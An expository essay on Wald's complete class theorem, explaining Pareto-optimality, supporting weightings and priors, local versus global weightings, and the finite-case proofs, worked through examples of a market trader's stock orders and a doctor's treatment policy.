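# The complete class theorem and whether taking every Pareto improvement means maximising one global weighting

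## Policies, environments and Pareto improvements

Complete class theorems are results in statistics and decision theory about choosing under uncertainty. The statistician Abraham Wald proved the first of them in the 1940s. They link two ways of judging a decision rule. One is to check whether any rival rule does better in at least one possible state of the world and worse in none. The other is to give each state a weight and add up how well the rule does across the states, using those weights. Under suitable conditions, a rule that no rival improves on in the first sense also has the highest weighted total for some choice of weights.

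The weights in the theorem look a lot like probabilities, so people cite it as a reason to be a Bayesian, which means assigning probabilities to whatever one does not know, revising them on evidence, and taking the action with the best expected result. Economists use nearly the same mathematics to weigh one person's welfare against another's. It is less clear whether an agent that takes every Pareto improvement must use one set of weights in everything it does or can use different weights in different choices, and the two possibilities are easy to confuse.

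### Scoring a policy

Suppose a trader has to order stock in spring for a market stall. The summer will be dry or wet, and the stall has room for ice cream, umbrellas or newspapers. Each way the world might be is an *environment*, so this example has two. A *policy* is a rule fixing what an agent does after each thing it might observe. If the trader observes nothing before ordering, a policy is just a choice of stock. A policy's *score* in an environment measures how well an agent following it does in that environment. The numbers below come from an example in Abram Demski's essay *Complete Class*, but the stall is invented.

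| Policy | Score if the summer is dry | Score if the summer is wet |
|---|---|---|
| Order ice cream | 10 | 1 |
| Order umbrellas | 1 | 10 |
| Order newspapers | 2 | 2 |

Filling in this table doesn't require a view about how likely rain is. Each policy has a list of scores, one for each environment. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, calls such a list a risk profile (statisticians usually count losses, so for them low numbers are good). Van Rooyen mentions two ways to then reduce the list to a single number: average the entries using probabilities, or look only at the worst one.

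Suppose the trader also has a seasonal forecast, which is right 80 per cent of the time whether the summer turns out dry or wet. That percentage is a *likelihood*, the probability of an observation in a given environment, and it also doesn't indicate how often summers are wet. With three kinds of stock and two possible forecasts, there are nine deterministic policies. One is to follow the forecast, ordering ice cream when it is for sun and umbrellas when it is for rain. In a dry summer, the trader then orders ice cream with probability 0.8 and umbrellas with probability 0.2, so the policy's expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. Its expected score in a wet summer is also 8.2.

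A *Pareto improvement* is a change that lowers no score and raises at least one. Switching from ice cream to umbrellas is not one, because it raises the score by nine in a wet summer but lowers it by nine in a dry one. Any row of the table would be a Pareto improvement on leaving the stall empty, which scores 0 in both environments. A policy is *Pareto-optimal*, or *admissible* in statistics, if no policy is a Pareto improvement on it. Philosophers often define the opposite property. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), for example, calls a strategy *dominated* if some alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A *complete class* is a set of policies such that every policy outside the set has a Pareto improvement inside it.

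Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on which other policies are available. Among the policies in the table, ordering newspapers is Pareto-optimal, because ice cream does worse in a wet summer and umbrellas do worse in a dry one. But the trader could also toss a coin between ice cream and umbrellas. This is a *mixed policy*, which uses a random device to choose among other policies. Its expected score is 5.5 in either environment, compared with 2 for newspapers, so newspapers are no longer Pareto-optimal if the coin toss is allowed. If the trader can also follow the forecast, the coin toss is not Pareto-optimal either, because following the forecast earns 8.2 in both environments. Always ordering ice cream is still Pareto-optimal, because no other policy reaches 10 in a dry summer.

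The policy is still Pareto-optimal even if the trader lives somewhere with a wet summer nine years in ten. Pareto-optimality is a weak requirement because it doesn't depend on how likely each kind of weather is, so a policy can meet it and still look foolish to anyone who takes those likelihoods into account.

### Adding up the scores

Such an opinion could enter through a *weighting*, which is a list of nonnegative numbers, not all zero, one for each environment. If a policy has scores s₁, …, sₙ and the weights are w₁, …, wₙ, the policy's total is w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ. A weighting *supports* a choice if the choice's total is at least as high as that of every available alternative. Only the proportions between the weights matter, so we can always scale them to sum to 1. Weights scaled this way and read as probabilities of the environments form a *prior*.

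Let p be the weight on a dry summer and 1 − p the weight on a wet one. With no forecast, ice cream totals 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p, and umbrellas total 10 − 9p. Ice cream is therefore at least as good as umbrellas exactly when p is one half or more. Newspapers total 2 whatever p is, while the better of the other two never falls below 5.5, so no weighting supports newspapers. This agrees with the result from the coin toss, and the complete class theorem for finite problems generalises it. Once the agent can mix policies, every Pareto-optimal policy has a supporting weighting. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) describes this geometrically, with the prior given by a flat surface that touches the set of achievable scores at the policy's point.

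The forecast changes the ranges. Always choosing ice cream is now supported only if p is at least 0.8, because 1 + 9p has to reach 8.2. Always choosing umbrellas is supported only if p is at most 0.2, and following the forecast is supported by any p from 0.2 to 0.8. An observer who watches the trader follow the forecast can therefore infer only a range of weightings. The trader may not have a weighting in mind. Support is a relation between a choice, its alternatives and a list of numbers, and it can hold even if the agent has done none of the arithmetic.

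### Environments, people and values

These definitions also apply when the columns are not kinds of weather. Each column can be any *criterion*, meaning anything by which policies are scored separately. The proof of the theorem needs only several ways of ranking the same options and a compromise between them. As Demski points out, it never uses the idea of an uncertain agent.

The columns can also stand for two friends, and the rows for three ways of spending a Saturday together. A Pareto improvement is then a change that makes one friend better off and neither worse off, which is the usual meaning in economics. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from a set of utility profiles, each listing how well off every person would be. It defines a profile as Pareto-optimal when no other profile in the set is at least as high for everyone and higher for someone. Weights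 on people are called welfare weights. Che and colleagues show that they can also be read as relative bargaining power, and in Demski's version they are each person's weight in a coalition. On both readings, they are shares of influence over a joint decision. The economist John Harsanyi reached similar weighted sums in the 1950s by a related route. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount, he assumed that the individuals and a social observer all maximise expected utility, added a Pareto principle, and derived that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

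A single person can also be torn between several things. The blog post *A fungibility theorem*, by a writer using the name Nisan, lists several, including your own welfare, your family's welfare, everyone's total welfare and the continued existence of human civilisation. If a policy for the rest of your life has a numerical score on each, the same theorem applies. The ratio of two weights is then the rate at which to trade one value for the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A hospital administrator who counts one ten-year-old's life as equal to the lives of five seventy-year-olds will move $100,000 from a use that saves eight old people to one that saves two children, because two children count for ten old people. Many people dislike stating such a rate, but Yudkowsky replies that an administrator whose spending fits no consistent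 rate could have saved more people in one group without saving fewer in any other.

These cases share the same arithmetic but differ in other ways. Only one environment is actual, so the trader ends up with either 10 or 1, whereas both friends live through the Saturday, and someone with several values gets a result on every one of them. Weights on people also depend on the units used to measure each person's welfare. Doubling all of one friend's scores and halving that friend's weight leaves every choice the same. The weights alone, even equal ones, therefore don't show whether the friends are treated fairly. Demski likes the parallel between expected utility and social utility, and calls it a mathematical pun, but adds that deriving both from Pareto-optimality does not make them the same thing.

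### A case for Bayesianism without bets

Philosophers and AI theorists are mostly interested in the theorem when its weights are read as probabilities. An *expected-utility maximiser* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is (its utility) and a probability to each way things might turn out, then picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. This raises the question of why anyone should decide that way.

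Two familiar answers appeal to exploitation. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and an agent whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept one. A *money pump* exploits circular preferences in a similar way. Someone who prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple and mushroom to onion will pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accept onion, then accept mushroom, ending up with the original slice and a penny less. Demski grants that both arguments are useful in practice but thinks they fail as foundations. They tie belief to willingness to bet and preference to willingness to pay, and then fault an agent's real decisions for what would happen in hypothetical games, a criticism that an agent who will never play those games could reasonably ignore.

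According to the complete class theorem, if no weighting supports an agent's policy, another available policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, judged by the agent's own scores. One can correct the agent by offering it that policy, which it has every reason to accept, whereas older arguments rely on a bookmaker who would take its money. After presenting many trades and gambles to motivate expected utility, Yudkowsky concedes that the real argument is Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration.

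The argument assumes a table that already has a number for each outcome in each environment, and with mixed policies those numbers are already expected scores. Thornley objects that the theorem starts from an agent whose preferences within each set of circumstances are complete (it can rank any two options or is indifferent between them) and transitive, so it does not apply to an agent without such preferences. An April 2026 post, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, similarly objects that the theorem begins by assuming a utility function. These objections seem right as far as they go. They limit the theorem to deriving weights across environments from the scores in each environment.

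### A weighting for every choice, or one for all of them

So far the trader has faced a single choice. A *situation* is a choice the agent may face, defined by the set of score combinations available there. Stocking the stall in town is a situation, whereas the dry summer is an environment. The trader does not know which environment is actual but can tell which situation this is once it arises.

With several situations in view, "the agent acts as if it had a weighting" can mean either of two things.

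- **The local claim:** for every situation, some weighting supports the choice the agent makes there.
- **The global claim:** some one weighting supports the choices the agent makes in every situation.

The two claims differ only in the order of "every" and "some". Every lock in a building has some key that opens it, but a single key opens them all only if there is a master key. A weighting that supports the choice in one situation is a *local weighting*, and one that supports the choices in all of them is a *global weighting*. A global weighting is also a local weighting in each situation, so the global claim implies the local one, but not vice versa.

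Suppose the trader also has a stall at the seaside for the same summer, which can sell either deckchairs or raincoats. Deckchairs score 9 if the summer is dry and 0 if it is wet, while raincoats score 0 if it is dry and 3 if it is wet. With no forecast, the trader orders ice cream in town and raincoats at the seaside. If p is the weight on dry weather, ice cream is optimal in town only when p is at least one half, as before. Raincoats are optimal at the seaside only when 3(1 − p) is at least 9p, which means p is at most one quarter. Each order is Pareto-optimal among the orders possible at its own stall, including those chosen by coin toss, and is optimal there under some local weightings. But no value of p meets both conditions, so no global weighting makes both orders optimal.

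In the comments under Nisan's post, Wei Dai objected on this ground. He considered a decision procedure that takes a set of feasible options and always returns a Pareto-optimal choice. He argued that such a procedure need not maximise any fixed weighted sum, because "for different feasible sets, you may need different weights". Another commenter replied that each decision allows a range of weights and that these ranges should overlap, so one could pick a weighting from the overlap, but the ranges for the trader's two stalls do not overlap.

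Writers who defend expected utility usually want the global claim. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* defines a local preference as which of two offered options an agent takes, and describes the hoped-for result as a penalty for any agent whose behaviour fits no consistent global ordering. The 2026 post on reflective stability tries to prove that a single dividing surface serves for all the scenarios an agent might face. In economics, Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) imagine asking someone who has made several decisions, "Can you provide a coherent account of what you were doing?" A trader could not give one if they justified their decision about the town stall by saying the summer would probably be dry, and their decision about the seaside stall by saying it would probably be wet.

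An ordinary Bayesian keeps the same prior from choice to choice and changes it only in response to evidence, and the trader has received no evidence between the two orders. The trader can therefore satisfy the local claim without being a Bayesian in this sense. An argument from Pareto improvements can establish the global claim only if the two orders together leave room for a Pareto improvement, even though neither does alone.

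## The complete class theorem for finite problems

Wald's theorem concerns one decision problem at a time, and it came out of practical statistics. In the 1930s statisticians had separate theories for testing a hypothesis, estimating an unknown quantity and giving a range of plausible values for it. Wald looked for a single theory of all three. He treated each as a choice among actions whose merits depend on facts the statistician doesn't know, as when an inspector tests a few items from a batch before accepting or rejecting the batch.

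According to the short history in Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), his 1939 paper attached a loss to each wrong decision and judged a rule by its expected loss. By 1945 he had recognised the link with John von Neumann's theory of games, which he later used in his proofs. Erich Lehmann introduced the concept of a complete class and proved the first theorem about one, for a narrow type of test. Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) then gave a general result. Under weak conditions, for any decision rule, some rule that is optimal under a prior does at least as well in every possible state. The 1950 book extends this to experiments that run in several stages, where the statistician also decides what to observe next. Wald and Wolfowitz's *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (1951) covers the case with finitely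 many states and decisions. For a textbook version with finitely many states, Wikipedia's *Complete class theorem* refers readers to Thomas Ferguson's *Mathematical Statistics* (1967).

Wald wrote that he discussed optimal rules under a prior mainly because they turned up in his basic results. He did not offer the theorem as an argument for Bayesianism. He thought that in many statistical problems one cannot assume that a prior exists, and that when one does exist, the experimenter usually doesn't know it.

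### Risk, Bayes rules and complete classes

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who is either ill or well. A test comes back positive with probability 0.9 if the patient is ill and 0.2 if the patient is well. Treating an ill patient or leaving a well one alone scores 1, and either mistake scores 0. With two possible results and two possible actions, there are four deterministic policies.

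| Policy | Score if the patient is ill | Score if the patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 1 | 0 |
| Never treat | 0 | 1 |
| Treat on a positive | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Treat on a negative | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each entry is an expected score. A doctor who treats on a positive is right about an ill patient when the test is positive, with probability 0.9, and right about a well patient when it is negative, with probability 0.8. In general, if uᵢ(a) is the score of action a in environment i, and P(x | i) is the likelihood of observation x there, a policy that takes action a(x) after x has the score

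sᵢ = Σₓ P(x | i) · uᵢ(a(x)).

Statisticians count losses instead. Here the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The *risk* of a policy in an environment is its expected loss there, so each risk is 1 minus the score in the table. (Wald also adds the cost of making the observations, which is zero here.) A *Bayes rule* is a policy that minimises the average risk under some prior, so it is the same as a policy with a supporting weighting. Wald calls it a "Bayes solution", and Demski, in *Complete Class*, prefers "Bayes-optimal" because "Bayes' rule" is also the name of the formula for revising probabilities on evidence.

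A complete class is a set of policies such that every policy outside it has a Pareto improvement inside it. It must contain every Pareto-optimal policy, because those policies have no Pareto improvements. But it can also contain any number of bad policies. The set of all policies is a complete class, since nothing is outside it. So is the set containing every Pareto-optimal policy plus "treat on a negative", which nobody should use. Proving that a set is complete therefore shows that an agent can ignore the policies outside it, but not that every policy inside it is worth considering.

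Wald calls a complete class *minimal* if no smaller part of it is complete. He shows that if a minimal complete class exists, it consists of exactly the admissible policies. Completeness without minimality is still a useful notion because a minimal complete class may not exist. With infinitely many policies, for example, each could have a Pareto improvement in the next, without end. Wald's 1947 result uses a still weaker notion, an *essentially complete* class, which only has to contain, for every policy, one that does at least as well in every environment. Such a class can leave out one of two policies with identical scores. These distinctions matter much less in finite problems, where Demski says it is a bit silly to talk about complete classes at all, because one can describe the Pareto-optimal policies directly.

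### The doctor's options

The doctor can also mix policies. Let a be the probability of treating after a positive result and b the probability of treating after a negative one. The two scores are then

- 0.9a + 0.1b if the patient is ill, and
- 1 − 0.2a − 0.8b if the patient is well.

The four deterministic policies have a and b equal to 0 or 1. To get values in between, the doctor can toss a suitably weighted coin after seeing the result, or pick one of the four policies at random beforehand. Wald points out that the two methods are equivalent. If we plot the score for an ill patient on the horizontal axis and the score for a well patient on the vertical axis, the achievable points fill a parallelogram with the four deterministic policies at its corners.

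Some of these policies have obvious Pareto improvements. If a doctor sometimes withholds treatment after a positive result and sometimes gives it after a negative one, then a is below 1 and b is above 0. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the score for an ill patient and 0.06 to the score for a well one. The doctor can keep making these changes until a reaches 1 or b reaches 0. "Treat on a negative" allows the largest change, because a starts at 0 and b at 1. Reversing that policy raises the score for an ill patient from 0.1 to 0.9 and for a well one from 0.2 to 0.8.

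The remaining policies treat every positive or no negatives (or both). On the graph, they form the two upper-right edges of the parallelogram, which meet at "treat on a positive". Moving along either edge improves performance in one environment and worsens it in the other. The theorem relates these policies to weightings, and its two directions have separate proofs.

### From weights to Pareto-optimality

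*If a policy has the highest total under a weighting whose weights are all positive, it is Pareto-optimal.*

Let the policy's scores be v₁, …, vₙ and the weights w₁, …, wₙ. Suppose another available policy, with scores t₁, …, tₙ, were a Pareto improvement. Then every difference tᵢ − vᵢ is at least zero, and at least one is above zero. The second policy's total exceeds the first's by

w₁(t₁ − v₁) + … + wₙ(tₙ − vₙ).

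No term in this sum is negative, and any term with a positive difference is positive because its weight is also positive. The second policy therefore has a higher total, which contradicts the assumption that the first had the highest. The proof needs every weight to be positive because an improvement confined to an environment with zero weight would leave the total unchanged.

This direction gives a quick way to check that a policy is Pareto-optimal. With weights of one half each, "treat on a positive" totals 0.85, always treating and never treating each total 0.5, and "treat on a negative" totals 0.15. A mixture's total is an average of the totals of the policies in it, so no mixture exceeds 0.85. "Treat on a positive" is therefore Pareto-optimal among all policies, including mixtures.

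### From Pareto-optimality to weights

*If a policy is Pareto-optimal and the agent can mix policies, some weighting supports it.*

This direction is more surprising because the weights don't appear in the assumptions. The standard proof, which Demski also gives, derives them from the geometry.

Let v be the point whose coordinates are a Pareto-optimal policy's scores in each environment. Let S be the set of all achievable points. Because the agent can mix policies, S is *convex*, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Let Q be the set of all points, achievable or not, that are Pareto improvements on v. Q is also convex, because any mixture of two Pareto improvements on v is at least as high as v in every environment and higher in at least one.

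S and Q have no point in common. A shared point would be an achievable Pareto improvement on v, and v has none.

At this step the proof uses a standard result, the separating hyperplane theorem. Given two convex sets with no point in common, one can always place a flat surface between them (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). In symbols, there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, and a number c such that

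- w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ ≤ c for every point s in S, and
- w₁q₁ + … + wₙqₙ ≥ c for every point q in Q.

These numbers will be the weights, once we have checked two things.

First, v lies on the surface. Since v is achievable, its total is at most c. Raising any one of its scores by a tiny amount gives a point in Q, whose total is at least c. As that amount shrinks to zero, the raised point's total approaches v's total, so v's total is also at least c and therefore equals c. No point in S has a total above c, so no available policy has a higher total than v.

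We also need to show that no weight is negative. If we raise v's score in environment i by 1 and leave its other scores unchanged, the new point is in Q, so its total is at least c. Its total is also c + wᵢ, because v has total c, so wᵢ is at least zero. This holds for every environment, and since the weights are not all zero, we can divide them by their sum to get a prior. The argument doesn't rule out zero weights, so the two directions don't quite match.

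For the doctor, v is the corner (0.9, 0.8), Q is the region above and to the right of it, and the surface is a straight line through the corner that keeps the parallelogram on its lower left. Lines with a range of slopes do this. If p is the prior probability of illness, "treat on a positive" totals 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8 + 0.1p. Never treating totals 1 − p, which is no better when p is at least 2/11. Always treating totals p, which is no better when p is at most 8/9. "Treat on a positive" is therefore optimal for every prior from 2/11 to 8/9 (about 18 to 89 per cent).

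In the middle of an edge, however, only the line along that edge works. A doctor who treats every positive and half of the negatives scores 0.95 with ill patients and 0.4 with well ones. That point lies in the middle of an edge, so the only prior that supports it is 8/9.

### Wald's own proof

The hyperplane argument shows that every Pareto-optimal policy is a Bayes rule. For the Bayes rules to be a complete class, every other policy must also have a Pareto improvement that is a Bayes rule. Wald proves this directly by treating the decision problem as a game between the statistician and Nature. He admits that we can hardly say Nature wants the statistician to do badly, but the mathematics of the game still applies.

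A cautious doctor might want the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible. The best policy is then to treat after 10 out of 11 positive results and never after a negative one, which scores 9/11 in both environments. Statisticians call such a policy *minimax*, because it minimises the maximum risk. In finite problems a minimax policy is always optimal under some prior, namely one that makes the best achievable total as low as possible. Here that prior gives illness a probability of 2/11. The doctor never chose a prior, and may reject the idea of having one, but still follows a policy that a Bayesian could have chosen.

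Wald proved the complete class theorem by applying the same reasoning to gains over an existing policy. The proof starts with any policy and subtracts its score in each environment from every policy's score there. The existing policy then has a gain of 0 everywhere, so a minimax policy for these gains cannot fall below 0 in any environment. The minimax policy is also optimal under some prior. It remains optimal under that prior with the original scores, because the subtraction shifts every policy's weighted total by the same amount. If the existing policy is not optimal under any prior, the two policies can't have the same scores in every environment. The minimax policy must then be better somewhere and worse nowhere, so it is both a Pareto improvement and a Bayes rule.

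Starting from "treat on a negative", this method leads to treating after 9 out of 11 positives and never after a negative, a gain of 7/11 in both environments. "Treat on a positive" is also an improvement, with a gain of 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. The theorem guarantees that the doctor can do better, but it doesn't identify a single best replacement.

### How the weights change after an observation

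Nothing in either proof assumes that the agent revises its weights on evidence. The revision follows from maximising the total. A policy's total under weights wᵢ is the sum, over environments and observations, of wᵢ · P(x | i) · uᵢ(a(x)). Grouping the terms by observation gives

Σₓ [ Σᵢ wᵢ · P(x | i) · uᵢ(a(x)) ].

The action taken after one observation appears only in that observation's bracket, so the best policy maximises each bracket separately. After observing x, the agent should act as if the weight on environment i were wᵢ · P(x | i), the prior times the likelihood. Dividing these weights by their sum gives Bayes' rule.

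If the prior probability of illness is 0.3, a positive result gives illness a weight of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and health a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the probability of illness rises to about 66 per cent. After a negative result the weights are 0.03 and 0.56, and the probability falls to about 5 per cent. Since both mistakes are equally bad, the doctor should treat after a positive result and not after a negative one. Wald proves that, in any finite problem, a policy is optimal under a prior exactly when, after every observation that has some chance of occurring, it uses only actions with the lowest expected loss under the revised probabilities.

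This also explains the limits of 2/11 and 8/9. At a prior of 2/11, illness and health have equal weights after a positive result, so at any lower prior it is better not to treat, even if the test is positive. At 8/9, they have equal weights after a negative result, so at any higher prior it is better to treat whatever the result.

The theorem compares whole policies, so a single prior must cover what the doctor does after both results. After either result, treating scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if well, and not treating scores the reverse, so neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. Someone who looked at each result separately could therefore find nothing wrong with treating after a negative or withholding treatment after a positive. But treating after a negative requires a prior of at least 8/9, and withholding treatment after a positive requires one of at most 2/11. No prior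 allows both, and doing both is the only policy in the table that has a Pareto improvement.

### Stakes and likelihood ratios

The weights are probabilities only relative to how we scored each environment. Suppose missing an illness is ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient, so that treating an ill patient now scores 10. The Pareto-optimal policies stay the same, since multiplying one environment's scores by ten doesn't change which policies do better there. But the priors that support "treat on a positive" now run from 1/46 to 4/9, or about 2 to 44 per cent. Someone who sees only what the doctor does can't tell whether the doctor thinks illness is likely or strongly wants to avoid missing it. We can separate the two in the theorem only because the scores are given.

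With two environments, we can also describe the Bayes rules as *likelihood-ratio* rules. A positive result is 4.5 times as likely if the patient is ill as if the patient is well, and a negative result is one-eighth as likely. A likelihood-ratio rule treats when this ratio is above a chosen threshold, doesn't treat when it is below, and may do either when the two are equal. Any threshold between 1/8 and 4.5 gives "treat on a positive". No threshold gives "treat on a negative", because that rule treats only when the evidence for illness is weaker.

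Wald shows that, for two environments and two decisions, the Bayes rules are exactly the likelihood-ratio rules. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed much of the theory of hypothesis testing without using priors, had already proved that likelihood-ratio rules with a positive, finite threshold are admissible. Wald describes the complete class theorem as, in a sense, the converse of their result, because it shows that every admissible rule in this case is a likelihood-ratio rule.

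The connection suited statisticians who wanted priors. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) argued from admissibility that personalistic statistics, which treats probabilities as a person's own opinions, was a natural late development of Neyman and Pearson's ideas, though he acknowledged that this was controversial. The shared mathematics shows that someone testing hypotheses in Neyman and Pearson's way can be acting like a Bayesian, but that person could accept this and still deny that the weights express anyone's opinion about the patient.

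### Demski's case against Dutch books and money pumps

Demski's 2018 essay uses the theorem to argue for making decisions in a Bayesian way, which wasn't Wald's purpose. He thinks such an argument should point directly to why deciding that way matters to the agent. In an earlier essay he tried to derive all of decision theory from Dutch books and money pumps. He thought the derivation succeeded but found it unsatisfying because it still relied on hypothetical games.

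Suppose the doctor would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the patient is ill, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the patient is well. Anyone selling both tickets makes a certain profit of 20p. The doctor's prices are therefore inconsistent, but a doctor who never bets on patients loses nothing, and the patients may be getting excellent treatment. Demski agrees with the many philosophers who think a Dutch book illustrates an inconsistency in someone's beliefs but doesn't prove that the person will come to harm.

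He makes a similar point about money pumps. He accepts that circular preferences can cause practical problems even when nobody exploits them. If you prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry, you might keep changing your mind and never get any ice cream. But the argument works only if you don't notice this happening and aren't allowed to consider the harm of indecision.

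A doctor who treats only patients who test negative can expect to make the right decision for 10 out of 100 ill patients and 20 out of 100 well ones. Treating only those who test positive would raise these numbers to 90 and 80. The switch improves the doctor's own score on a decision the doctor really faces, which is why Demski describes the argument as helping the irrational agent. He also hopes that if arguments like this give real reasons to be rational, they could help teach people to reason better.

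## Mixing, zero weights and infinitely many environments

The proof for finite problems assumes the agent can mix policies. Even then, some of the weights may be zero, and with infinitely many environments there may be no ordinary weights. All three limitations matter to someone who uses the theorem to argue for having a prior.

### Options with nothing between them

If a trader has no forecast and can't toss a coin to choose between orders, newspapers at (2, 2) are Pareto-optimal, as are ice cream at (10, 1) and umbrellas at (1, 10). But no weighting makes newspapers the best choice. The trader could therefore accept every available Pareto improvement and still order newspapers every year, which no Bayesian would do.

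On a graph, the options are three separate points. This set isn't convex, so the separating hyperplane theorem doesn't apply. Whatever weighting we use to draw a line through (2, 2), ice cream or umbrellas will lie above it. A much better third product could have the same problem. If it scores c in both summers, it is Pareto-optimal whenever c is above 1, but no weighting supports it unless c is at least 5.5.

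Tossing a fair coin to choose between ice cream and umbrellas gives expected scores of (5.5, 5.5), which rules out newspapers. A biased coin can also do this. If the coin picks ice cream with probability r, the expected scores are 1 + 9r and 10 − 9r, and any r from 1/9 to 8/9 gives a Pareto improvement over newspapers.

It is reasonable to assume that the trader has a coin to toss. It is less clear why an expected score of 5.5 should count as better than a certain 2. In a dry summer the coin-tossing trader scores either 10 or 1, and a trader who would lose the pitch after scoring 1 might prefer newspapers.

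The usual reply is that this trader's scores are wrong. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, we can give each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. If losing the pitch is a disaster, its number should be low enough to reflect that. This seems right, but it means the mixing assumption requires the trader to already maximise expected utility when the only uncertainty is about the coin.

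Demski thinks an argument for using probabilities shouldn't begin by assuming them, and *Complete Class* sketches a way to avoid this. Likelihoods are easy to remove. If the true temperature is zero and the thermometer is unreliable, we can treat this as two environments, one in which the thermometer reads zero and another in which it reads one. Every likelihood is then 0 or 1.

Demski treats coins in the same way. A mixed policy becomes an ordinary policy that observes a coin, and each environment splits according to how the coin lands. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom says roughly that combining two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which of them you prefer. Demski says that once the coins are part of the environments, any violation of independence allows a Pareto improvement. He gets numerical scores from a theorem by Marcus Pivato, which also doesn't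 require the continuity axiom, although some scores may then be infinite.

In the stall example, splitting on the coin gives four environments: dry with heads, dry with tails, wet with heads and wet with tails. Ordering ice cream on heads and umbrellas on tails scores 10, 1, 1 and 10, while newspapers score 2 in all four. The coin toss is no longer a Pareto improvement, so newspapers are Pareto-optimal again. To rule them out, the trader must rank patterns of results across heads and tails within a dry summer, and treat the two sides of the coin alike. The sketch seems to use Pivato's theorem to turn such rankings into numbers. If it works, it improves on assuming a probability of one half, but it still has to assume symmetry.

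Some agents don't need to randomise. Suppose a forecaster states a probability that a coin will land heads, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Choosing between 20 and 60 per cent with equal probability has an expected loss of 0.40 if the coin lands heads and 0.20 if it lands tails. Saying 40 per cent loses 0.36 and 0.16. Duanmu and Roy (2016) prove the general version in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. If actions can be averaged and the loss is convex, meaning that the loss from an average action is never more than the average of the losses, then the average action does at least as well as the random choice in every environment. The complete class theorem therefore applies to this forecaster even if they never randomise.

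Similarly, Che and colleagues point out that the set of welfare levels people can achieve is convex if every lottery over social outcomes is possible, or if people have diminishing returns and can divide what they share. For example, two friends who can split a Saturday between the beach and the cinema may not need to toss a coin to choose between them.

Without mixing or a substitute for it, we can show only that every Pareto-optimal option maximises some function of the scores. Newspapers, for example, maximise the lower of the two scores, which is 2 for newspapers and 1 for each alternative. More generally, a Pareto-optimal option with scores v₁, …, vₙ maximises the smallest of the differences sᵢ − vᵢ, where s₁, …, sₙ are the scores of whichever option is being measured. The Pareto-optimal option gets 0, and an alternative that got more would be better in every environment, so none does.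 This formula contains the Pareto-optimal option's own scores, so we can infer almost nothing from it about what the agent will choose next.

### A forecast of zero

The coin forecasting example also shows why the theorem can't guarantee positive weights. Let q be the forecast probability of heads. The loss is (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails.

Saying 0 per cent is Pareto-optimal, because it loses nothing on tails and every other forecast loses something. If the prior probability of heads is p, the expected loss is

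p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p. Only a prior that rules heads out completely supports a forecast of 0 per cent.

We can see why by looking at small moves away from zero. Moving the forecast from 0 to 1 per cent adds 0.0001 to the loss if the coin lands tails and reduces it by 0.0199 if it lands heads, a ratio of 199 to 1. Moving only to 0.1 per cent raises the ratio to 1,999 to 1. The ratio grows without limit as the move shrinks, so if the forecaster gives heads any positive weight, however small, some small move away from zero lowers the weighted loss.

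This depends on being able to make moves as small as we like. If the rules allow only whole percentages, the smallest move is to 1 per cent, and any prior up to half a per cent supports staying at 0. Similarly, if there are finitely many environments and the agent can mix finitely many policies, the set of scores is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners like the doctor's parallelogram. Every Pareto-optimal policy then has a supporting prior that gives every environment a positive probability. For example, always treating is optimal for the doctor at a prior of 0.95 as well as at 1. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, cite this theorem from David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick's 1954 textbook.

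Demski calls priors without zeros "non-dogmatic" and says that the separating hyperplane gives one. This is right for polytopes if we choose the hyperplane carefully, since some of the available ones may have zero weights. A zero weight matters for learning because it stays at zero whatever the agent observes. Someone certain that a coin will land tails can therefore make Pareto-optimal forecasts and still be unable to learn otherwise.

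### Ties and limits

Zero weights also affect the converse, because an option that maximises a weighting with a zero in it may still allow a Pareto improvement. Suppose the trader can also order ice cream in cardboard boxes that fall apart in the rain, scoring 10 in a dry summer and 0 in a wet one. Ordinary ice cream, at (10, 1), is a Pareto improvement. But if all the weight is on a dry summer, both orders total 10, so the cardboard boxes also maximise the weighted total.

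Together, the two directions of the theorem show that, in a convex set, every option with a strictly positive supporting weighting is Pareto optimal, and every Pareto-optimal option has a supporting weighting, possibly with some zeros. Neither converse holds in general. The forecast of 0 per cent is Pareto optimal but has no strictly positive supporting weighting, while the cardboard boxes have a supporting weighting with a zero in it but are not Pareto optimal. As Che and colleagues note, the economist Menahem Yaari obtained an exact match by weakening Pareto optimality: an option in a convex set has a supporting weighting, zeros allowed, exactly when no alternative raises every score at once. Few traders would be satisfied with this weaker requirement, which the cardboard boxes meet because nothing beats their score of 10 in a dry summer.

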